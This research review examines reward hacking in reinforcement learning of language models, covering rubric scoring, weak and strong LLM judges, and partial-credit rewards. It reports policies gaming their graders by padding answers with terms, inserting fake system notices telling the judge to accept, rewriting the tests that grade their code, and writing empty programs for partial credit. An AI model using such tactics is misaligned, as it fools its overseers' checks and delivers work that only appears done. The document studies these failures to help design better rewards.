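ProRubric stops an answer from making up for a missed criterion with points from the same group, but not with points from other groups. In the car accident rubric, an answer that fails the emergency group but completes the other three groups gets 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. An answer that completes only the emergency group gets 0.25. Adding material can still raise the reward, which helps explain why ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

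A stricter design makes the whole reward depend on the decisive criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an answer zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. Both methods are for questions about images, but either kind of rule could give the long chest pain answer zero, however much it covered.

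Merging all of ProRubric's groups into one makes the reward pass or fail, which weakens the training signal. When the researchers did this, appropriateness stayed at 36.9 but coverage fell to 33.5. For about two thirds of the prompts, all eight sampled answers received the same reward.

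## The view that training conditions decide what gets exploited

Skalse and colleagues proved that practically every useful reward has a gap, yet many training runs end without the policy exploiting one. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in training conditions. On this view, whether a policy exploits a gap depends on how often it finds the exploit by chance and whether it still has anything to learn from the real task. The same rubric and grader could then produce a policy that does the task in one run and a policy that stuffs its answers with domain terms in another.

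### A hidden reward for one word

The most direct experiments with vocabulary come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which offers hosted training for AI models, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on short writing tasks for 100 steps, in batches of 128 responses. The reward had two parts:

reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

The visible part of the reward came from automatic checks of the instructions in the prompt. The hidden part was 1 if the response contained a chosen word, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. The policy was not told about the word. Since the word had no bearing on the task, its spread across responses measured the hacking directly, without a judge.

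Prime Intellect trained a separate policy for each of several words, to vary how often a policy would produce its word by chance. The prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
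| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

At a rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five batches. By step 100, it was in 47.7% of the stories and still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rare exploits take longer to spread.

The percentages in the lower rows are imprecise because they seem to come from very few stories. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean one story with "Tuesday", two with "copper" and three with "ocean". Frequency may not be the whole explanation. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key. To fit in "Tuesday", the policy started writing a different kind of story, and the shares of nine other tracked words moved by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron".

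### When the task stops teaching

The other experiments used prompts with instructions. One prompt asked for a short response about the benefits of exercise that had to pass nine checks, such as having exactly five sentences, no commas, and the word "energy" at least twice. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word the same and changed only how the program calculated the visible score.

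| Visible score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half the responses had the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passes | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any check passes | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

If every response in a group has the same visible score, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ, so it alone determines the advantages. This happens when no response can pass or when all of them do. The word spread more slowly when the policy could still gradually improve at the visible task.

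Hacking emerged fastest under conjunctive scoring, which had reduced the reward for bare mentions in the medical experiments. A strict rule can therefore backfire if the policy can rarely satisfy it and another part of the reward still gives credit for words.

An attempt to block the hack also made it worse. Prime Intellect added a check that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". But the check also rules out common words like "have" and "every", so the visible score stopped improving early and adding the hidden word became the easiest way to gain reward. A response that already contained "have" lost nothing more by adding "silver". Adding it could also raise the reward for a response with no "v". If the program averaged ten checks, breaking one would lower the reward by (1 − w)/10 and the word would raise it by w, so the reward would increase overall whenever w was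 above 1/11.

Warnings in the prompt did no better. The hack took off at step 64 with no extra instruction, and at step 41 when the prompt told the policy not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 66 without the warning and step 53 with it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, and that small models process "do not" poorly. Counting how often the untrained models wrote "silver" under each prompt would test this. Permission to "optimize for any scoring patterns" had no consistent effect. With it, the smaller model started hacking at step 51, and the larger one did not hack within 100 steps.

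From these results, Prime Intellect infers three conditions for a hack to take hold:

1. The hidden reward varies between the responses in a batch.
2. The policy has some chance of producing the exploit before training.
3. The visible reward does not dominate the learning signal.

The first two follow from the way training compares sampled responses. The third is the main finding, and it rests on the difficulty experiments, which give only one onset per setting. Repeated runs of the same setting can differ a great deal. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models wrote code and could cheat on the tests. For each of eight training recipes, it used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, with an average error of 23.5%. If Prime Intellect's runs are similarly noisy, the difference between 47 and 51 steps means nothing, and the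 difference between 58 and 77 is weak evidence. The difference between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

### Gaps that policies leave alone

Other policies have trained on rewards with obvious gaps and never exploited those gaps. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them rewrite the file that tested their answers. Six of the eight models never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated but stayed in the data because the filter kept everything that passed the tests. Most of the models now learned to cheat to some extent, and two cheated on more than 80% of problems at their peak. In a follow-up that held the amount of data fixed, models started cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples cheated.

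For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, one of which required only a particular string in a comment. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for them.

These results fit the claim that policies only need more time to learn rare exploits, provided that the time needed can be longer than anyone trains. They also show that a flaw in the reward is not enough to predict what a policy will do.

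### Multiplying two rates

An exploit can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates and call the result *exposure*:

exposure = (share of the policy's responses that show the pattern) × (the judge's false-positive rate for it)

Multiplying this by the number of responses per step gives the number of times per step that training will initially reward the pattern. The following example uses the false-positive rates of a real judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, but the shares of responses are invented. It assumes 256 responses per step, as in the experiments.

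| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system notice telling the grader to accept | 4.0% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" show the answer is correct | 2.5% | 61% | 3.9 |
| "Correct", with a promise of theorems that never come | 1.0% | 90% | 2.3 |

The policy produces the fake notice most often, and the judge accepts the promised theorems most often. But exposure selects the claim about algorithms, which ranks second on both measures.

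Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved mathematics problems. They trained it using GRPO, and the only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each final answer with the correct one. They tracked 14 patterns, including a lone "{" and the opener "Thought process:". The untrained policy almost never produced any of them, with 19 occurrences in 174,760 responses, so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between three starting policies so that the shares did not depend on what the judges accepted.

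They then ran 36 training runs of 300 steps each against seven judges. In 12 of these runs, the policy exploited at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest share of responses in two. In five runs, as in the example, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest share.

Smaller experiments planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded a prediction before each run. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Four of these runs used the judge from the example, two for each of two pairs of patterns. In a run with the first pair, the policy wrote the claim about algorithms in 2.13% of its responses and promised theorems in 0.59%, and it exploited the claim first. In a run with the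 second pair, it promised theorems in 1.40% and wrote the fake notice in 1.87%, and it exploited the promise first. The promised theorems had the same false-positive rate both times, so a designer could not have predicted these results from the judge's weaknesses alone.

A judge's overall accuracy was an even worse predictor of whether policies would exploit it. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

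Exposure also predicted when a pattern took hold. In the main runs, no pattern took hold if it would initially earn fewer than about two rewards per step. Above that level, onset came after roughly 280 steps divided by the number of rewards per step. Without planting, every pattern would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Extending the formula that far gives an onset after about 10,000 steps, which would explain why untouched policies looked safe over 300 steps. But Lyu and colleagues did not test the formula at such low rates.

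A pattern with high exposure is not always exploited. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which would replace it, and they were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so switching to the pattern would hardly have raised the policy's reward.

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, and the 12 runs share three starting points. In the main experiment, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would get in by accident. At the broader task of separating patterns that a policy exploited from those it did not, false-positive rates alone did nearly as well as exposure, scoring 0.937 compared with 0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patterns are mostly symbols, openers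 and bare claims of correctness, and the promise of theorems comes closest to the vocabulary of a field.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation. The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both sets, but an accepted exploit on a hard problem stood out more from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

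The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide a cleaner comparison by keeping the problems the same. They let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code, and limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The models started cheating sooner when the limit was tighter. Difficulty also seems to matter after training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that trained models cheated more often at harder versions of most of the games it tested, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that some models cheated only on harder variants of its tasks.

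Prime Intellect's hack also spread faster when the task was too easy, which seems to contradict the mathematics experiments. The difference probably comes from how each exploit was rewarded. The hidden word added a bonus to the visible score, so including it still raised the reward when every response passed. In the mathematics experiments, an empty opener received only the same reward as a correct answer, so a policy that usually answered correctly had little to gain from it.

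How a graded reward combines its tiers affects how long mentions can raise the score. If an answer earns only the highest tier it reaches, as in the temperature example, a working function gets 1.0 with or without the word "threshold", so the mention tier matters only while the policy often fails. If the grading program adds up points instead, mentions can still raise the score after the policy has mastered the task.

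In Deng and colleagues' runs, training on easy problems first and hard ones later led to cheating earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with whatever exploits the policy has found. Sampling more answers per problem could also make cheating start earlier, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

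They also found that a policy that exploited the reward more often before training did not always begin doing so routinely any sooner. The initial rate may be enough to compare patterns within one run, but comparing training recipes takes more information.

### Why policies should find domain terms early

None of these experiments rewarded a field's own terms in a task from that field, but Prime Intellect's word frequencies suggest what would happen. "Whisper" was in most of the forest stories before training, so the model earned rewards for it from the first step. Domain terms would also be rewarded early, because on-topic answers already contain them and the prompt often supplies them. For example, a prompt about daily temperatures and a threshold already contains the word "threshold". This is an inference from stories about forests, but the exposure calculation supports it. If a keyword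 rule accepts every mention, and 30% of a weak policy's 256 responses per step are on-topic text without a working function, training rewards about 77 of these responses per step. In the mathematics experiments, patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewards, which would take between three and eleven steps at this rate.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some support for this view. It adds a hidden bonus for one feature to a judge's score and records when a 4-billion-parameter policy begins to exploit the bonus. It also calculates an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

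| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

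On both tasks, the policy found a feature sooner if that feature tended to accompany good answers, as domain terms usually do. Six runs with one model can't establish a general rule, and the features differ in other ways. For example, when asked, the untrained model produced the words every time but the format only 66% of the time.

Giving the task more weight may not prevent this. According to *GDPO*, a model trained on several rewards often maximises a much easier one first, regardless of how the rewards are weighted.

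A reward tier for mentioning a term harms the policy when only some responses contain the term and those responses are less likely to be real attempts. Once every response earns the tier, it has no effect, so finding the reward early is not harmful by itself.

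## Would a better grader be enough?

A more accurate grader should reduce reward hacking, but researchers disagree about how much would remain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this most directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies with a weak judge and a strong one, then checked whether the answers had also improved in ways the rubrics did not cover.

### Two judges and a panel

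Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with additive scoring. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one training run and GPT-OSS-120B judged another, with all other settings the same.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The panel was not used in training, but it periodically regraded the policies' answers with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging, not from the criteria or the arithmetic.

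When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel is not always right. The researchers compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79 and 82. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, which makes it as good as the panel by this measure, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

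### How much of the new credit is wrong?

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training judge marked it met now but had marked it unmet 25 steps earlier. A new credit was wrong if all three panel members marked the criterion unmet. The *exploitation rate* is then

(weight of the new credits that are wrong) / (weight of all new credits).

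The following example uses part of the chest pain rubric, with invented verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel members accepting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | not met | met | 3 |
| Explains how to tell the causes apart | 5 | not met | met | 0 |
| Explains what the tests would show | 5 | not met | met | 0 |
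| Names the likely treatment | 5 | not met | met | 1 |
| Mentions risk factors | 5 | met | met | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 25, and the wrong ones account for 10 of it, so the exploitation rate is 40%. One panel member accepted the credit for naming the treatment, so it does not count as wrong. The calculation excludes risk factors because the judge had already credited them at step 100.

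With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller policy when trained on medical prompts with the weak judge.

The rate can rise without the policy finding more ways to fool its judge. It would also go from 39% to 65% if the weight of wrong credits stayed at 39 while the weight of sound ones fell from 61 to 21. But other measures show that training with the weak judge did harm. On HealthBench, which neither judge graded, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at step 450.

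Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) found a similar split between judges when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Sonnet's score for the trained model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, reaching 72%. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token, which helps explain why people still train with weak judges.

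A policy that trains for long enough can fool even a strong judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge described above. Among judges that scored answers without reasoning first, larger ones delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Giving the largest of them rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not prevent it either. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first eventually scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B, but only by learning to write answers that deceived it too.

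### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described the mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into six types.

| What the judge did | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a requirement that had several | 32.9% |
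| Accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the precise claim | 21.1% |
| Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| Accepted fewer items than the criterion required | 3.1% |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both. A better judge seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

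Topic matching accounted for 21.1% of the judges' mistakes. That is not the chance that a mention earns credit, so it need not conflict with the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding only the name of a topic earned nothing. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria. If topic matching caused a fifth of those errors, it would affect about 2% of the criteria, or less than one in a rubric of 30.

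Besides bare mentions, the category also includes answers that make a specific but inaccurate claim about the right subject, which the edit did not imitate. The edit changed an untrained model's answers, which may already have earned any credit available for being on topic, while the wrong credits went to policies that were learning what their judge would accept. The judges also differed, and the wrong credits included some on science rubrics. Regrading the edited answers with GPT-4o-mini would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

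### A warning sign that needs no panel

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They call it the *self-internalization gap* and calculate it in three steps:

1. Show the policy a prompt together with its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in view, and again without it.
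3. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average over all the prompts.

If the averages were −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap would be −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy writes nearly the same answers whether or not it is given the rubric. Before training, the rubric makes a big difference. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model was given the rubric and 0.25 when it was not.

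Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at about step 250, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run. A designer could have used the gap to stop training near that peak without consulting the panel.

But the gap treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so it cannot show what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a designer relying on it would have continued training.

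### The same models without the rubric

The researchers then had the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, the panel's majority switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 304 of 432 prompts when it no longer had the rubric. Replacing the training judge with the panel would therefore not have solved the problem.

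Without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge still made a large difference. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge.

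However, the panel judging without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, so these instructions probably raised the untrained model's share of the preferences. Also, no doctors compared the answers.

### What the rubrics paid for

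Mahmoud and colleagues blame the rubrics for this reversal. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but it can hardly list every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that forbade something or required the judge to check correctness made up only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the second group slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

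Most of these presence criteria required more than vocabulary. About half of the total weight went to specific claims, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Criteria that required only a mention of a topic carried 3.3% of the weight. The policy improved on them from 35.0% to 58.4%, but their weight was so small that this accounted for less than one point of the 13.5-point rise in the total score. Specific claims accounted for about six points, and safety disclaimers for about three.

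The evidence that presence criteria caused the decline in quality is correlational. The researchers compared eight checkpoints from one run, in which the policy met more presence criteria, wrote longer answers and made more false claims as training went on. They adjusted for differences between prompts, but quantities that all grow during training will still correlate even if none causes the others. They did not train another policy on rubrics with fewer presence criteria to see whether its answers stayed shorter and more accurate. Meeting more presence criteria correlated with more false claims per answer (0.20) but not with a larger share of false claims (−0.01), which suggests that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

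On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. But the rubrics cannot explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy was not trained on them and the panel did not see them when rating.

### Judge, criteria or scoring?

Adding a known flaw to the judge while keeping the rubric the same gives the clearest evidence that a judge's flaws do harm on their own. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary training on medical prompts raised a small policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward also included a bonus for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4. With a bonus for self-praise instead, it fell to 36.1.

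With the judge unchanged, either the criteria or the scoring could be changed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding up the points, because grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The rubrics may also be incomplete, since adding one criterion about staying on the question helped too, and combining it with ProRubric helped more. The pattern was similar with a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, whose scores showed a loss of 19.3 points. The added criterion recovered 3.6 of those points, ProRubric 5.9, and the two together 8.2.

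But the training judge did not apply the added criterion as written. It marked the criterion unmet on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised this share to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the "unmet" verdicts on the original answers and found 52.0% of them unwarranted. The criterion worked largely as a penalty on length, so part of its benefit came from the judge misapplying it.

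Changing how the reward is calculated can also limit how far a policy exploits a judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues kept the same judge and criteria but left a random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that a shortcut aimed at one criterion would raise the reward only some of the time. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score Sonnet gave late in training was 30.1% in medicine, up from 28.2% with the full rubric, and 57.4% in science, up from 50.4%. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The science score still dropped 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

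In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found support for the incomplete-rubric explanation by changing only the criteria. Before training, they had a language model write answers that met every criterion in a rubric but contained a serious defect. For example, if a rubric checks only the name of France's capital, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia can get full marks. After a separate judge confirmed the defect, another model revised the rubric so that the answer lost points.

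After up to seven rounds of this, they trained three small policies. The revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatic ways of writing rubrics. On one benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate was 18.2% after training on the unrevised rubrics and 24.3% after training on the revised ones. But a method that refines rubrics without such attacks reached 22.8%, and the researchers did not measure reward hacking directly during training.

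Whether criteria or weights matter more may depend on the task. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises both during training. Freezing both lowered the score by 3.17 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 4.40 on a dental imaging benchmark. Revising the criteria mattered more for HealthBench, while adjusting the weights mattered more for the dental questions.

Judges without a rubric noticed the decline in quality, but *ARES* (2026) found that policies trained without a rubric scored lower. With the same data and training method, policies trained on a judge's overall impression averaged 49.53 across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 51.79 for those trained with one general rubric and 52.69 for those trained with rubrics written for each question.

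### An experiment that would separate them

Each of these experiments leaves at least one of the three possible causes unchanged or changes two of them at once. To separate them, researchers could train the same policy on the same prompts under every combination of the following conditions:

- **Judge:** GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B.
- **Criteria:** the original rubric, or the same rubric with added criteria for false claims, irrelevance and padding.
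- **Scoring:** a weighted sum, or groups that pay only if every criterion in them holds.

This gives eight combinations, or 24 runs with three repetitions of each. The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues each used 16 high-end GPUs for about a day and a half, so the whole experiment would take roughly 14,000 GPU-hours.

In every run, the judge should give a separate verdict on each criterion and leave any grouping to the program, so that changing the arithmetic does not also change the judge's task. Experts should check a sample of verdicts on the added criteria to see whether the judge applies them as written. They should also compare the final answers without seeing the rubric, because the judges and any panel of language models may miss the same problems.

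If the grader is the main problem, the strong judge should prevent most of the decline under either rubric and either scoring method. If missing criteria are the main problem, adding them should help with both judges. If summing is the main problem, grouping should help with both rubrics. The causes may also interact. For example, a criterion against false claims can do little if the judge cannot recognise them.

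## Should unfinished work earn anything?

Partial credit is meant to give a weak policy something to learn from, but it also rewards policies for writing empty programs and padded answers. The simplest remedy would be to reward only finished work. Several experiments suggest that this loses surprisingly little, but in others, small models learned almost nothing from such a reward.

### Programs that print "0"

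In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve competition problems in less common programming languages, such as Lua and Fortran. The reward was 1 if a model's program printed the right output for every example input and 0 otherwise.

For comparison, they trained Qwen 3 4B on Lua two more times with an extra tier that gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" earns this reward, so the tier can reward programs that make no progress, even though a program that runs seems closer to a solution than one that crashes. The policies learned to write such programs, often calling them a "draft" answer, and their reward from the tier grew faster than their reward from full solutions.

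| Reward for wrong output | LiveCodeBench problems solved (%) | Held-out Codeforces problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| 0.2, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| 0.2, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench difference could be partly chance, because two other ordinary runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58. The gap is much larger on the Codeforces problems, which resemble the training problems, but there are only 105 Codeforces problems in the test. The policies with the extra tier still learned, since the untrained model solved just 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

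A tier for code that merely runs can also lead policies to write empty programs. The researchers tried one other tier, for code that passed only the examples shown in the prompt, and policies tended to copy the expected outputs into their programs.

The best evidence for a binary reward comes from Fortran, which Qwen 3 4B hardly knew. The untrained model made 32 attempts at each of 5,369 training problems and wrote 158 correct programs, a success rate of 0.09%, so fewer than 3% of the groups of 32 could have contained a success. Yet after one pass through the problems, the trained model solved 15% of the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench, up from 0%. Large groups help here because a single success among 32 attempts has an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, compared with 2.65 in a group of eight. The prompt also helped by including advice on Fortran's pitfalls, which OpenAI's o3 had written after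 reading some of the faulty programs.

However, two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve with the same method, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

### Format without answers

A model rewarded only for form can lose skills it already has. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was trained on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for putting its answer inside the requested tags. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

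But the same format reward did no visible harm when it was a minor part of a larger reward. With a weight of 0.3 on format and 0.7 on the right answer, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Rewarding only the right answer brought accuracy to almost the same level, 0.335. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the collapse from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to dismiss.

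A bachelor's thesis compared more elaborate rewards on the same kind of problem. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of three rewards:

| What the reward included | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Right answer and format | 48.4 |
| The same, plus terms for length and repetition | 22.8 |
| All of these, plus phrases such as "Step 1" and "Next" | 29.9 |

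Rewarding phrases like "Step 1" led the policy to use them in nearly all outputs. With the simplest reward, which gave no credit for these phrases, the policy still used them in 64.9% of outputs, presumably because working in steps helped it reach the answer.

Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the phrases may not be the problem. Accuracy was higher with the phrases included than with the length and repetition terms alone. The length term is a likelier cause, because it penalised a short wrong answer more than a long one. In a group of wrong answers, the policy could therefore gain reward by writing more, and three of the five runs in the middle row collapsed. The simplest reward wasn't binary, since it gave 0.2 for a wrong answer in the right format. The thesis is evidence against adding more reward components, but it doesn't show that unfinished work should earn nothing.

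The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* compares a truly binary reward with a graded one on school mathematics. The binary reward scored 35.91% and the graded one 33.18%. That gap of 2.73 points is smaller than the 3.94-point spread in a later test of the same model, where three runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 36.06% and 40.00%.

### When almost nothing passes

The case for partial credit is strongest for a model that can barely write valid code. In nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO*, a programmer describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write OCaml, a language with strict type rules. So few of the model's programs passed their tests that a binary reward, which gave 0 to both nonsense and nearly correct programs, left it little to learn from. The programmer switched to a graded reward that gave credit for passing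 the type check, compiling and passing tests.

On 1,000 test problems, the trained model's code compiled in about seven in ten attempts, up from two in ten before training. It also solved more problems, but that improvement was smaller, and many programs that would once have failed to compile now compiled and failed their tests. For example, when writing a function to extract exchange rates from text, the untrained model called a string function that OCaml's standard library does not have. The trained model's version used real functions but labeled every rate "USD-EUR".

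Getting there required closing several loopholes. In one run, the policy collapsed into writing endless `(* BEGIN *)` and `(* END *)` markers, which are OCaml comments and do nothing, like the comment-only Python file. In another, it filled its answers with code-block markers because a bug gave malformed blocks a steady partial score. Policies also apologised instead of writing code, since an apology earned the same 0 as a serious attempt that failed. Even with a working reward, the policy often produced answers that reliably earned middling scores instead of making riskier attempts at a full solution. The experiment shows that graded rewards can work for such a model, but not how much better they are than binary ones, because nilenso did not publish a finished binary run for comparison.

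Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, set out larger tiers for a 1.3-billion-parameter model writing Python:

| What the program does | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Fails to parse | 0 |
| Parses as valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

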